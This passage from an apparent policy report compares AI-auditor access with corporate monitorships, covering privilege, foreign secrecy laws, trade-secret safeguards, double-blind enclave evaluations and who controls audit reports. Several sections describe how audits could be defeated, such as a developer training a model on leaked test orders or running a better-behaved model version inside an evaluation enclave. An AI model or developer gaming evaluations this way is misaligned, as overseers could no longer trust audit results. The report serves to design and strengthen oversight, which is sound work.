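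The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted every loss of control as one violation, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant, which OpenAI could easily afford. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, and that could cost far more. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

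A developer in this position has a reason to send every incident to its lawyers first and to show auditors as little as possible. Withholding legal advice is sensible, because showing an auditor counsel's assessment of the California case could let the state argue that OpenAI had waived the privilege. The developer gains less by withholding facts, since Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and the state can demand the logs whether or not an auditor has seen them.

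Keeping facts from auditors can also become part of the case against a company, since Bonta blames OpenAI's "lack of transparency" for hiding the extent of its violations. But an auditor does add one real risk, because it creates interview notes and draft findings that would not normally be privileged and that a plaintiff could subpoena. The parties should agree at the start how long the auditor keeps its notes and how quickly it must tell the developer about a subpoena. Once a lawsuit is likely, neither party should destroy relevant notes to keep them out of the case.

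## Handling foreign data and secrecy laws

A company that waives its own privilege is still bound by other countries' criminal laws. If a bank's Zurich branch gives customer files to an American monitor, its staff may face prosecution in Switzerland, but if the branch refuses, the bank may breach its settlement in the United States. AI developers can face the same conflict because they have users, staff and servers in many countries.

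### What the main laws forbid

Data-protection laws restrict what companies may do with information about people. Blocking statutes and secrecy laws protect states and businesses, so these laws can cover a document that contains no information about people.

| Law | What it restricts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 48 and 49 | Sending personal data outside the EU, including in answer to a foreign order | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
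| French blocking statute, Articles 1 and 1 bis | Sending economic or technical information to foreign authorities or for use in foreign proceedings | Six months in prison and €18,000, or €90,000 for a company |
| Swiss Criminal Code, Article 271 | Doing a public authority's work for a foreign state on Swiss soil | Three years in prison, more in serious cases |
| Swiss Criminal Code, Article 273 | Revealing business secrets to foreign authorities, organisations or companies | Three years in prison, more in serious cases |
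| Swiss Banking Act, Article 47 | Revealing a bank customer's information | Three years in prison, or five if done for gain |
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | 5 million yuan and loss of the business licence |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
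| China's law on international criminal assistance, Article 4 | Giving evidence or help to foreign criminal proceedings without approval | None stated in that law |

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including an employee's name in an email. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over such data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The company may still send the data on another ground that the GDPR recognises. Article 49 lists exceptions for when no other ground applies, including explicit consent and legal claims. These exceptions suit a single transfer better than a monitorship. Employees may not feel free to refuse their employer's request for consent, and the exception for legal claims covers only occasional transfers, whereas a monitor may collect files every month for three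 years.

A contract is usually a better basis. Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli (2019) explain in *The Guide to Monitorships* that the monitor may need to agree with the company on how to protect the data, and then sign similar agreements with any accountants or data-processing firms on the monitor's team. Individual EU countries can also add stricter rules.

The French statute dates from 1968, and prosecutors rarely used it for decades. In 2007, France's highest court upheld the only well-known conviction, that of a lawyer fined €10,000 for seeking information for an American lawsuit. Since April 2022, a company that receives a foreign request has had to report it to an economic security office in the Ministry of the Economy. The office should say within a month whether the statute applies, so the company can show its monitor an official opinion instead of its own lawyer's.

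Switzerland enforces its rules more readily. In 2021 its Federal Supreme Court upheld an asset manager's conviction under Article 271 for giving clients' files to the US Justice Department without permission. Companies can ask the federal government for permission.

The Chinese laws require approval from the authorities but don't specify whether a private monitor who reports to foreign prosecutors counts as a law-enforcement body. A careful company will assume that giving a file to the monitor amounts to giving it to the prosecutors.

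### How American courts weigh the conflict

In 1980 a light aircraft made by two French state-owned companies crashed in Iowa, and the people injured in it sued. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to request evidence through a treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention, because the blocking statute forbade a direct answer. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987). It held that the treaty was optional, and that a blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. The Court pointed to five considerations for judges to weigh:

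- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- whether refusing would harm important American interests, or complying would harm those of the other country

Lower courts often also consider the hardship to the company and whether it has acted in good faith. Suppose a monitor under a consent decree asks a bank's Paris branch for 60 emails about one sanctioned customer. The request is specific, the emails may be the only evidence of who approved the payments, and the United States has a strong interest in enforcing its sanctions. A judge would probably order the bank to produce the emails even though they originated in France. A request for the branch's whole email archive would be much weaker, because it is not specific and a sample might work as well.

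Judges often doubt that a company will be punished abroad for disclosing information. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld contempt fines of $10,000 a day against a Beijing company that had cited Chinese secrecy law to avoid disclosing its assets.

Only a court can apply this test with binding force. A monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement has to rely on prosecutors. Under their policy on cooperation credit, the company must prove that foreign law forbids a disclosure and look for lawful ways to provide the material. An AI auditor can also use the five considerations as a fair basis for arguing about a refusal.

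### Contract terms and workarounds

Like Binance's Treasury terms, Volkswagen's settlement over its diesel cars makes an exception for conflicts with other law. The exception in the US Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017) applies where Volkswagen reasonably believes that access would be "inconsistent with applicable law". Volkswagen must then work with its auditor to resolve the matter to the auditor's satisfaction, in a way that is "consistent with applicable law". If the auditor thinks Volkswagen has broken these terms, the auditor must promptly tell the Justice Department.

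The decree does not specify which country's law is "applicable". Its recitals state that other countries' laws "shall not affect the Defendants' obligations", which suggests that German law does not excuse the company from them. But the access clause would be odd in a settlement with a German carmaker if it referred only to American law. An agreement should name any foreign laws that count as applicable. It should also require a company that refuses a request to propose another lawful way of providing the information, because otherwise the company can refuse and wait.

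The right workaround depends on the law. Reviewing files inside the country often makes it easier to comply with the GDPR, since the monitor can take away conclusions instead of personal data. In Switzerland it can increase the legal risk, because Article 271 of the Criminal Code punishes unauthorized official acts carried out for a foreign state on Swiss soil. The company should seek permission from the Swiss authorities before the monitor's team arrives.

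Redacting names helps with data protection and bank secrecy laws, but much less with the French statute or China's Data Security Law, which can cover a production schedule that names no one. Local staff can read such documents in full and report what they find. The lead monitor then depends on their summary, so the local team should keep numbered references to the originals in case of a dispute.

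Barkow and colleagues suggest remote transaction testing and video interviews for branches that a monitor can't visit. These methods suit a branch in a war zone, but data laws still apply because remote testing usually sends the data abroad. The guide advises the monitor and company to settle the rules for transfers well before fieldwork. In some countries, the company must consult employee representatives before an interview, and employees may expect to review the notes afterwards.

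France developed another solution by routing monitors' reports through its own authorities. When Technip, Alcatel-Lucent and Total settled American bribery cases between 2010 and 2013, each had a French monitor. A French anti-corruption service checked the monitors' reports against the blocking statute before the Americans received them. A 2016 law gave this role to a new agency, the Agence française anticorruption. In later bribery settlements with Société Générale and Airbus, American prosecutors imposed no monitor of their own, and the French agency reviewed the companies' compliance programmes.

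Routing information through the home authority gives the company a lawful way to share it and gives the monitor an official who can say what can be shared. But the home authority may want to protect a national champion. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for the authority's review and let the monitor tell the foreign government how much the authority removed.

### Volkswagen's redactions

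Volkswagen had admitted using software that recognised emissions tests and ran its pollution controls properly only during them. The American case covered about 590,000 cars. Even before the settlement, the company had cited German privacy law in refusing to disclose executives' emails to the Justice Department in the civil suit. Barton's *Volkswagen's Privacy Conundrum* (2016) predicted that the company would find a way to produce the emails, because American judges rarely accept foreign privacy law as a reason to withhold evidence.

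Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, wrote confidential reports as monitor under Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement and public reports as auditor under its 2017 consent decree. In his first public report, in August 2018, he complained that Volkswagen had redacted documents. The company had cited attorney-client privilege and data protection, according to Stol.it's *US-Kontrolleur fordert höhere Transparenz von Volkswagen*.

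The Associated Press's *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal* reports that Thompson said he had raised the redactions "on numerous occasions" and disagreed with some of the privilege claims. He wanted the matter resolved in the next reporting period so that he could do his job. It was not clear what kind of information Volkswagen had blacked out, so outsiders could not judge who was right. His quoted objections are more about privilege than data protection, where Volkswagen may have had a stronger case.

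Volkswagen promised to improve how it provided information and to discuss the subject with Thompson more often, according to DW's *VW auditor* (2018). The best public account of its procedures comes from a later German court case, described in Clyde & Co's *German court lifts multimillion Euro GDPR fine against Volkswagen* (2025). The company had an agreement with its works council, a detailed guide to redaction and an internal review of documents before disclosure. If Thompson insisted on an unredacted version, the company decided case by case whether the law allowed this and recorded the decision.

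When Thompson reviewed staff bonuses, for example, Volkswagen gave him pseudonyms for employees whose bonuses it had cut for misconduct, but real names in ordinary bonus discussions. This makes sense because an accusation of misconduct can harm an employee more than a routine bonus figure can.

According to Volkswagen, Thompson's third public report, in June 2020, found no new violations. Beveridge & Diamond's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete* records that he announced in September 2020 that the company had met its commitments under the plea agreement. The redactions did not stop him from finishing his work, but this does not prove that each one was justified.

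#### The German fine

Thompson had complained that Volkswagen showed him too little, but the data-protection authority of Lower Saxony fined the company €4.3 million for failing to tell employees properly, and in advance, that he would receive their data. On 26 February 2025 the Hanover Regional Court acquitted Volkswagen. It held that a privacy policy, a letter about the monitorship and an intranet notice had together told employees enough, and that Volkswagen did not have to notify each of them separately.

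Most of the alleged violations involved employee numbers without names. The court called these "quasi-anonymous" for Thompson, who could not link a number to a person and had little reason to try. He had the right to demand names, but the court regarded this as a test of the company's cooperation rather than a regular investigative tool.

The court based that reasoning on an EU judgment, *SRB v EDPS*, that was still under appeal. In September 2025 the EU's highest court accepted part of the reasoning, ruling that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. But it also ruled that the sender's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the sender can identify them. Volkswagen could match employee numbers to names, so a company in its position should still inform its staff.

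The acquittal became final on 10 June 2025, when prosecutors withdrew their appeal, according to Volkswagen's lawyers, Latham & Watkins. 2B Advice's *Volkswagen successfully defends itself against high GDPR fine and warnings* (2025) reports that they had to withdraw it because a signature was missing. No higher court therefore tested the reasoning behind the acquittal. In five related cases, the Hanover Administrative Court sided with Volkswagen in only two.

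The episode gives companies little reason to refuse access altogether. The fine concerned what Volkswagen had told its employees, a problem that good notices can fix, and it was small compared with the $1.45 billion civil penalty in the American decree.

### Which AI records contain personal data

An AI auditor can avoid much of the problem by starting with material that doesn't describe real people, such as the mock orders used to test the hospital's purchasing agent, but the other records need more care.

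| Record | Personal data it may contain | A practical way to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Mock orders and their results | Usually none | Ordinary access under the contract |
| Deployment logs | Users' names and messages, sometimes patients' details | Review in the region where the data is stored, with names coded |
| Training data | Text about people from websites or customers | Searches on the developer's machines |
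| Incident files and staff messages | Names of employees and users | Labels such as "Engineer 4", with real names on request |
| Model weights | Possibly personal details that the model memorised | Tests on the developer's servers |

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If an auditor can get the model to output a patient's address, sending its weights abroad may also send the address.

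The developer may not be entitled to share the hospital's logs. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a supplier that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The hospital will usually be the controller and the developer its processor, so the developer needs the hospital's instructions before it shows the logs to an auditor, and an audit agreement that only the developer and auditor sign does not provide them.

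#### Looking without taking a copy

The European Data Protection Board treats remote access from outside the EU by a separate organisation as a transfer, even if the auditor can't download anything. Letting an auditor in San Francisco read logs on a Munich server through a locked-down screen therefore counts as a transfer. If she flies to Munich and reads them there, it is less clear whether this is an international transfer, but the developer is still disclosing personal data and needs a legal basis for it.

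Letting the auditor ask questions and receive only totals is safer, but totals can still reveal what one person did. Suppose the Lyon hospital has 41 buyers, and the auditor learns that 12 of them overrode the agent in March. If a second query shows that 11 of the 40 day-shift buyers did so, the auditor can work out that the one night-shift buyer did too. The developer can refuse to answer questions about small groups, but that wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large. It also has to check each query against earlier ones or add small random errors to the totals.

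Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend sharing as little data as the task requires, only with people who need it and only for a limited time. They recommend this for security, but the same precautions help satisfy the GDPR.

#### What removing names can and cannot do

A US court relied partly on the removal of identifying details when it ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. However, it is hard to remove all such details from free text. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people who shared her surname. A hospital log could also identify someone without naming them if it mentions "the only night pharmacist in Lyon".

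The developer should replace names with consistent codes, keep the key to the codes from the auditor, and have software and then a person check a sample for revealing details. The auditor should promise not to try to identify anyone. After the 2025 judgment, these steps strengthen the argument that the auditor does not receive personal data. The hospital must still tell people where their data goes.

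A stricter American rule took effect in April 2025. The Justice Department now restricts or bans many deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, even if the data is coded or encrypted. For health data, the threshold is 10,000 people, which a hospital group could easily reach. An audit firm with Chinese owners or staff based in China would have to check the rule before opening the logs.

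### Model weights and foreign nationals

US export law can apply even if the weights never leave the building. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The rule applies only if the material is controlled for that country, and it does not cover permanent residents or people with asylum.

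The rules on whether a model's weights are export-controlled have changed quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A developer that refuses a French auditor because of "export control" should therefore identify the material's current classification and the licence requirement for France. Admitting only US citizens goes further than the deemed export rule requires.

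Export law may restrict some other records more clearly than it restricts the weights. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon may include technical details that are themselves controlled. The developer can give those files to cleared staff on the auditor's team and show the others only the scores.

### Records held by Chinese developers

Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a foreign auditor can run white-box tests on a downloaded copy without the developer's help. Training data, deployment logs and incident files stored in China are harder to obtain. Sending personal information abroad may require a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate, although small transfers can be exempt. Exporting data that the state classifies as "important" requires a security assessment.

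Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is a weaker objection to a purely private audit, because a private auditor is not a court or a law-enforcement body. The objection is stronger if the auditor has agreed to pass its findings to a foreign government. Most of the French blocking statute also concerns foreign authorities and proceedings. A broad duty to report to a regulator makes an audit more useful, but can make it harder to carry out in China and France.

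Accounting offers a precedent. For more than a decade, China kept the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, from fully inspecting Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could have stopped trading in those companies' shares. Regulators from the two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. They could see complete audit files but could not take away some of the personal information in them. In December the Board announced that it had obtained full access.

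The accounting firms could have faced punishment for ignoring the Chinese restrictions, but the authorities could lift those restrictions when they had a strong enough reason. An auditor who meets a similar refusal should ask which official could approve the request and whether the developer has applied for approval.

### Telling a legal bar from an excuse

The auditor can often tell a real legal bar from an excuse by looking at what else the developer does with the data. If the developer's engineers in California read logs from Munich every day, EU law evidently allows some transfers to the United States. The developer may still need a new contract to share the logs with an outsider, but that justifies a delay of a few weeks, not a permanent refusal.

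As with privilege claims, the timing of an objection can be evidence of bad faith, though it does not prove it. An objection raised on the first day and covering every German log is more credible than one raised after the auditor asks about a particular leaked bid.

For each refusal, the auditor should ask for:

- the exact law and article, the penalty, and which records it affects
- a written opinion from an independent lawyer in that country, addressing these records and not data transfers in general
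- a statement of where the records are, who already has access from abroad and on what legal basis
- any application to the relevant authority, with its date and the reply
- the least restrictive alternative that the company considers lawful, and the date when it could start

The company can redact legal advice from these documents, but it should be able to explain the law without revealing its litigation strategy. If it says that asking the authority is pointless, the auditor can ask for an example of a similar application that failed.

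Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent withholds 3,000 logs from German hospitals, citing only "the GDPR". A good answer to the auditor's questions might be that the logs contain patients' names, that the hospitals have not yet approved the disclosure, and that a German member of the audit team could read coded copies in Munich from 10 May. The auditor should accept that offer and check 50 coded logs against the originals on site. If the developer offers no alternative and can't explain why its own American staff may read the same logs, the auditor has good reason to report the refusal as unjustified. In either case, the report should name any countries whose records the auditor did not see. Leaving out a region also affects the statistics, as a later section explains.

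## Protecting trade secrets during the audit and in the report

A company that cannot rely on privilege or foreign law may still object that a file contains a trade secret, such as reward rules that a developer spent two years refining. If the secret matters to a lawsuit, an American judge normally orders the company to produce it but limits who may see it and how they may use it. A valid claim of attorney-client privilege, by contrast, lets the company withhold legal advice however much its opponent needs it.

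Sharing a trade secret with an auditor also carries less legal risk than sharing legal advice. A company that shows legal advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege, even if the outsider promised confidentiality. A trade secret disclosed under such a promise keeps its legal protection, because the law requires the owner to take reasonable measures to keep it secret and a confidentiality agreement is one of them. A developer can therefore show an auditor its reward rules under such an agreement and still sue a rival that steals them.

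Monitorship practice follows the same approach. Binance's Treasury terms have no exception for trade secrets, and the law firm Covington & Burling's blog, Inside Government Contracts, notes that companies often have little leverage to withhold sensitive business information from a monitor unless it is privileged. OpenAI's terms with Apollo, by contrast, let OpenAI withhold material if sharing it would endanger intellectual property.

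AI developers have more to lose from a leak than most companies under a monitorship. A rival that copied a model's weights would have the product, while one that copied a bank's compliance manual would still have to build the bank's business. This risk justifies stricter safeguards than a monitor usually accepts, but it justifies refusing access only if none of the safeguards would work.

### Controlling what leaves the building

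The simplest safeguard is to let the reviewer read a document without keeping a copy. Covington's lawyers recommend this for monitorships, and the judge in the California authors' case against OpenAI adopted a version of it for training data. However, if the company later disputes a finding, the reviewer has only notes to support it. The company can solve this by keeping a numbered, unaltered copy of everything the reviewer relied on.

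For larger amounts of data, the auditor can work on the developer's machines while the developer limits how much data leaves them each day. Apollo Research has suggested this for reviews of training runs, according to MINT Lab, a research group that follows AI governance. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so a full copy is about 1,000 gigabytes. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy the model. Each day, the auditor could still take out about 10,000 transcripts of 100 kilobytes each.

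The limit on export speed does not protect a short secret. A one-page description of how the developer trained the model would take less than a second to export, so a person or a program also has to check what the auditor exports.

An auditor can also test a model's weights without having access to them. The auditor writes the test, the developer's engineers run it, and the auditor receives only the results. For example, the engineers might fine-tune the hospital's purchasing agent on 20 examples of price coordination and return its replies to 500 mock orders. The auditor then has to trust that the engineers ran the right test on the right model.

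Brundage and colleagues hope that fingerprinting will reduce the need for this trust. An auditor would send a model a set of questions and use the answers to detect significant changes in its weights. They caution that researchers don't yet understand the method's limits and have hardly studied whether it would detect a change in the model's standing instructions or filters. Until the method is better understood, the auditor can watch the engineers run the test, or include some orders whose results it already knows from its own use of the agent.

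### Limiting what people can take with them

An auditor who has read the reward rules will remember them after handing back the laptop and could take them to a rival. In October 2026, AI companies and evaluators discussed ways to prevent this, according to Reuters. They discussed having the company's employees observe the evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

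Using observers has the same disadvantage as having company lawyers in an interview, because the observers learn which files interest the auditor. A log of the files each person opened, readable only by the security team, protects the secrets almost as well as observers do.

A ban on working for two developers at once is reasonable for individuals, but could have serious drawbacks if it covered whole organisations. METR's study of Anthropic overlapped with its Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, so an organisation-wide ban would have forced METR to choose between them. An audit firm can instead assign a separate team to each developer, as law firms do when they act for competing clients.

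A cooling-off period extends the restriction beyond the end of the audit. In American patent cases, courts often bar lawyers who have seen an opponent's technical secrets from drafting patents in the same field for two years. An AI auditor might similarly agree not to join a rival developer's research staff for a year.

The two-year rule for corporate monitors protects the monitor's independence rather than the company's secrets, by stopping the company from rewarding a lenient monitor with later work. An AI auditor may need both kinds of restriction, but together they would rule out most employers who want the auditor's skills. The developer should therefore apply these restrictions only to people who saw information that will still be valuable a year later.

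### The RUSI taskforce's framework

Developers often object to outside access on grounds of "security" without saying what they fear. A taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to make such objections more specific. Drawing on three online workshops and the views of 39 experts, it identified seven risks of giving outsiders access to closed models (Hurel et al.). The table applies these risks to an audit of the hospital's purchasing agent and suggests a safeguard for each.

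| Risk | How it might arise | A suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Somebody copies the weights through the auditor's connection | Keep the weights on the developer's servers and limit outgoing data |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on the agent's saved answers | Limit bulk exports and delete them after the audit |
| Model manipulation | A version that the auditor altered reaches customers | Give the auditor a separate copy to fine-tune |
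| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A list of messages that defeat the agent's filter leaks | Send the list only to the staff who will fix the filter |
| Accidental exposure | A screenshot in a draft report shows the reward rules | Let the developer check the draft for secrets |
| Credential compromise | A thief steals an auditor's password | Require a physical security key as well |
| Access persistence | The auditor's login still works three months later | Make every login expire automatically |

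Several of these could end in what the taskforce calls weaponisation, where somebody uses the model to do harm.

The framework also has a matrix that rates how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The taskforce divides the safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. It also wants the field to agree on shared security standards and common names for levels of access, and to revise both as threats change.

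The main benefit in a negotiation is that the developer has to name the risk it is worried about. If it refuses to share activations because it fears model theft, the two sides can discuss a limit on outgoing data. A developer worried about stolen passwords would have little reason to withhold a printed test report, since reading it requires no password.

The severity ratings are experts' judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive. Google supported the project and staff from leading developers took part, so evaluators may want to argue that some ratings should be lower. The taskforce did not consider access by regulators or law enforcement.

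### Testing in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Auditors also have secrets to protect. If the developer learns the 500 mock orders, it may train the agent to pass them, either deliberately or by accidentally including the orders in a training dataset. A monitor has a milder version of this problem, since a bank that knew which 200 alerts the monitor would check could tidy those files first.

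The auditor normally sends test questions through the developer's own interface, where the developer could record them. Contracts and promises not to log the questions reduce the risk, but the auditor can't easily check that the developer honors them. Giving the auditor the weights would solve the problem, but developers almost never agree to it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

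Google DeepMind announced a pilot of another solution on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind test of a proprietary model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, tested that model on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

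In a pilot evaluation of Gemini, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or Gemini's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that wrote the pilot's software.

#### How the enclave works

Both sides sent their material to a secure enclave on Google's cloud service. An enclave is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with a key that no other software can read, so someone who opened the machine and inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

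Before sending anything, each side needs to know what software the enclave is running. The chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side can compare the hash with the one it expects. This check is called attestation (unrelated to OpenAI's attestation of what its employees say).

Encryption alone would not have protected AVERI's questions, because a program inside the enclave could have copied them out. So both sides have to approve all the code before it runs. But Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's code for grading the answers may too.

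The designers let each side black out parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes ordinary calculations, such as adding two tables of numbers, but nothing that could send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, because the hidden parts can't send the evaluator's questions to Google.

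In the full procedure, one side starts the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other privilege. Both sides check the hash, upload their material and review each other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both approve, and sends the results to whoever they chose beforehand. In AVERI's test, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. According to MINT Lab, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini.

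#### What it cost

Trask and colleagues estimate that the encryption itself adds less than 5% to the computing, which would add at most five hours to a test that normally takes 100. They took this figure from a 2023 article by the chip maker NVIDIA and did not measure it in the pilot. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance on newer chips, but NVIDIA has an interest in this claim because it sells the chips.

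The larger cost was staff time for legal agreements and code review, for which Trask and colleagues give no figure. AVERI took no payment for its work, so the pilot also provides little guidance on what a similar commercial audit would cost.

#### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues disclose:

- Google could not run Gemini using only publicly available code without a major engineering effort, so some of the code was neither open to inspection nor checked against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
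- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and confirm that they got the same hash.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because Google was the cloud provider, owned the model and helped verify the enclave. An enclave normally protects its users from the cloud provider, which would have to collude with the chip maker to break the protection. Nothing suggests that Google saw the questions, but Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" goes somewhat further than AVERI could check for itself. A cloud provider with no stake in the model would be a better host.

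The method also has to work on larger models. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried an earlier version on GPT-2, an old public model, using five rows of public data. Moving to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a big advance, but it is one of Google's smaller models and ran on a single chip. The largest models need many chips working together. NVIDIA's newer systems can protect up to eight chips at once, and Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as their next step.

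The pilot used only questions and answers, so it provided roughly black-box access. An enclave could in principle also run approved code that examines activations. The auditor would still need evidence that the enclave held the weights customers use, because a developer could upload a better-behaved version. To address this problem, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype meant to let users verify that the model they are using passed its audit.

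Hiding the questions also hinders safety work. If the purchasing agent leaks a bid in response to an order that the developer never sees, the developer will have a harder time reproducing and fixing the fault. The auditor can disclose the orders that caused failures and replace them with new ones before the next test.

### Why monitors' reports are mostly secret

A company that has let a reviewer see its secrets will then worry that the report could reveal them. Monitors' reports to prosecutors usually stay confidential, but people outside the government have tried to obtain them in two main ways.

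The first was to ask a court. HSBC settled a money-laundering case in 2012 after drug traffickers moved more than $881 million through the bank. The settlement, a deferred prosecution agreement, required a monitor for five years. Because prosecutors had filed a charge, they needed a judge's approval to suspend the deadline for a trial. The judge approved on condition that he could supervise how the agreement was carried out, and he later demanded the monitor's annual reports.

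A member of the public then asked to see the first report. The government and HSBC objected that publication would make employees less candid with the monitor and show criminals where the bank's controls were weak. The judge ordered the release of a redacted version anyway.

The Second Circuit reversed his order in 2017. It held that carrying out the agreement was the prosecutors' job, and that a judge could not supervise them without some sign of misconduct. The judge therefore had no need for the report, so the public had no right to it as a court record. Defence lawyers Bruce and Marinzel welcomed the ruling for preserving confidentiality, but the appeals court based it on the separation of powers. It did not decide whether candour and commercial secrecy outweighed the public's interest in the report.

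The second way was to ask the government under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. In 2013 the investigative journalism non-profit 100Reporters asked the Justice Department for records about the monitor of Siemens. The German engineering company had pleaded guilty in a bribery case in 2008. The request covered the monitor's work plans, reviews and reports, the information he had requested, and what Siemens had told him about possible corrupt payments.

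The Department released about 500 pages and withheld about 4,300 under three kinds of exemption. These cover confidential commercial information, personal privacy, and advice that officials receive before they make a decision. The exemption for advice exists because advisers may be less candid if they expect their advice to become public.

In June 2018 a federal judge in Washington, who had read a sample of the documents, found that the Department had withheld some of them properly but had often withheld too much. According to Inside Government Contracts, he held that the exemptions did not cover the monitor's final work plans, parts of the exhibits to the monitor's annual reports, or the sections of those reports that summarised good practice in the industry. He told the Department to recheck its redactions and release whatever it could separate from the protected passages.

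The ruling makes it harder to withhold a whole report just because some of its pages are sensitive. However, in 2019 the Supreme Court made commercial information easier to withhold by ruling that the government does not have to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. A request like the one about Siemens might now produce fewer commercial details.

Companies may also give a monitor fewer documents to keep if those documents could be published. The Act covers only records that the government holds, so Covington's lawyers advise companies to show documents to the monitor without handing over copies. If the monitor agrees, a prosecutor who later doubts a finding has less evidence to check it against.

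### What the public cannot judge

Without the reports, outsiders can't tell whether a monitor did thorough work or whether prosecutors were right to accept it. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed with the HSBC ruling but was troubled by this lack of oversight. She wrote that prosecutors who decide alone whether a company has kept its agreement act as "prosecutor, jury, and judge", and urged Congress to give courts a role.

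The arguments for secrecy are stronger for some parts of a report than for others. Employees may well speak less freely if their words could be published, which is a good reason to protect interview notes. That reason doesn't apply to a final work plan, which contains nothing employees said in confidence. Publishing a weakness in a bank's controls is dangerous while the weakness lasts, but much less so once the bank has fixed it. For example, if a bank failed to screen payments below $9,000, the monitor could describe the fault publicly a year after the repair without helping anyone launder money.

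Volkswagen's case shows that public reporting is possible. If all of Larry Thompson's reports had been confidential, outsiders would probably not have known about his dispute with the company over redactions.

### Who controls an AI auditor's report

AI auditors usually intend to publish, so the developer's influence over the text matters more than it does in a monitorship. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI then endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

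Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

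Anthropic's distinction makes some sense, because an inexperienced firm is more likely to publish a secret by mistake. But a right to check the report for secrets would deal with that risk, and a right to approve the report goes much further. A new firm that hopes to join the trusted group also has a strong reason not to displease Anthropic in its first report. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded partner, counts as new, the most closely watched of these reports would need Anthropic's approval.

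A contract that Reuters saw gives the developer a narrower right, barring the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. But nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so the developer could still use such a clause to block most of a report.

METR worked under a similar right when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR was free to publish anything based only on information that had become public. METR was satisfied with how this worked. But an informal understanding gives little protection in a serious dispute, and a communications team's main concern is the company's reputation. Engineers and lawyers are better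 placed to judge whether a passage reveals a trade secret.

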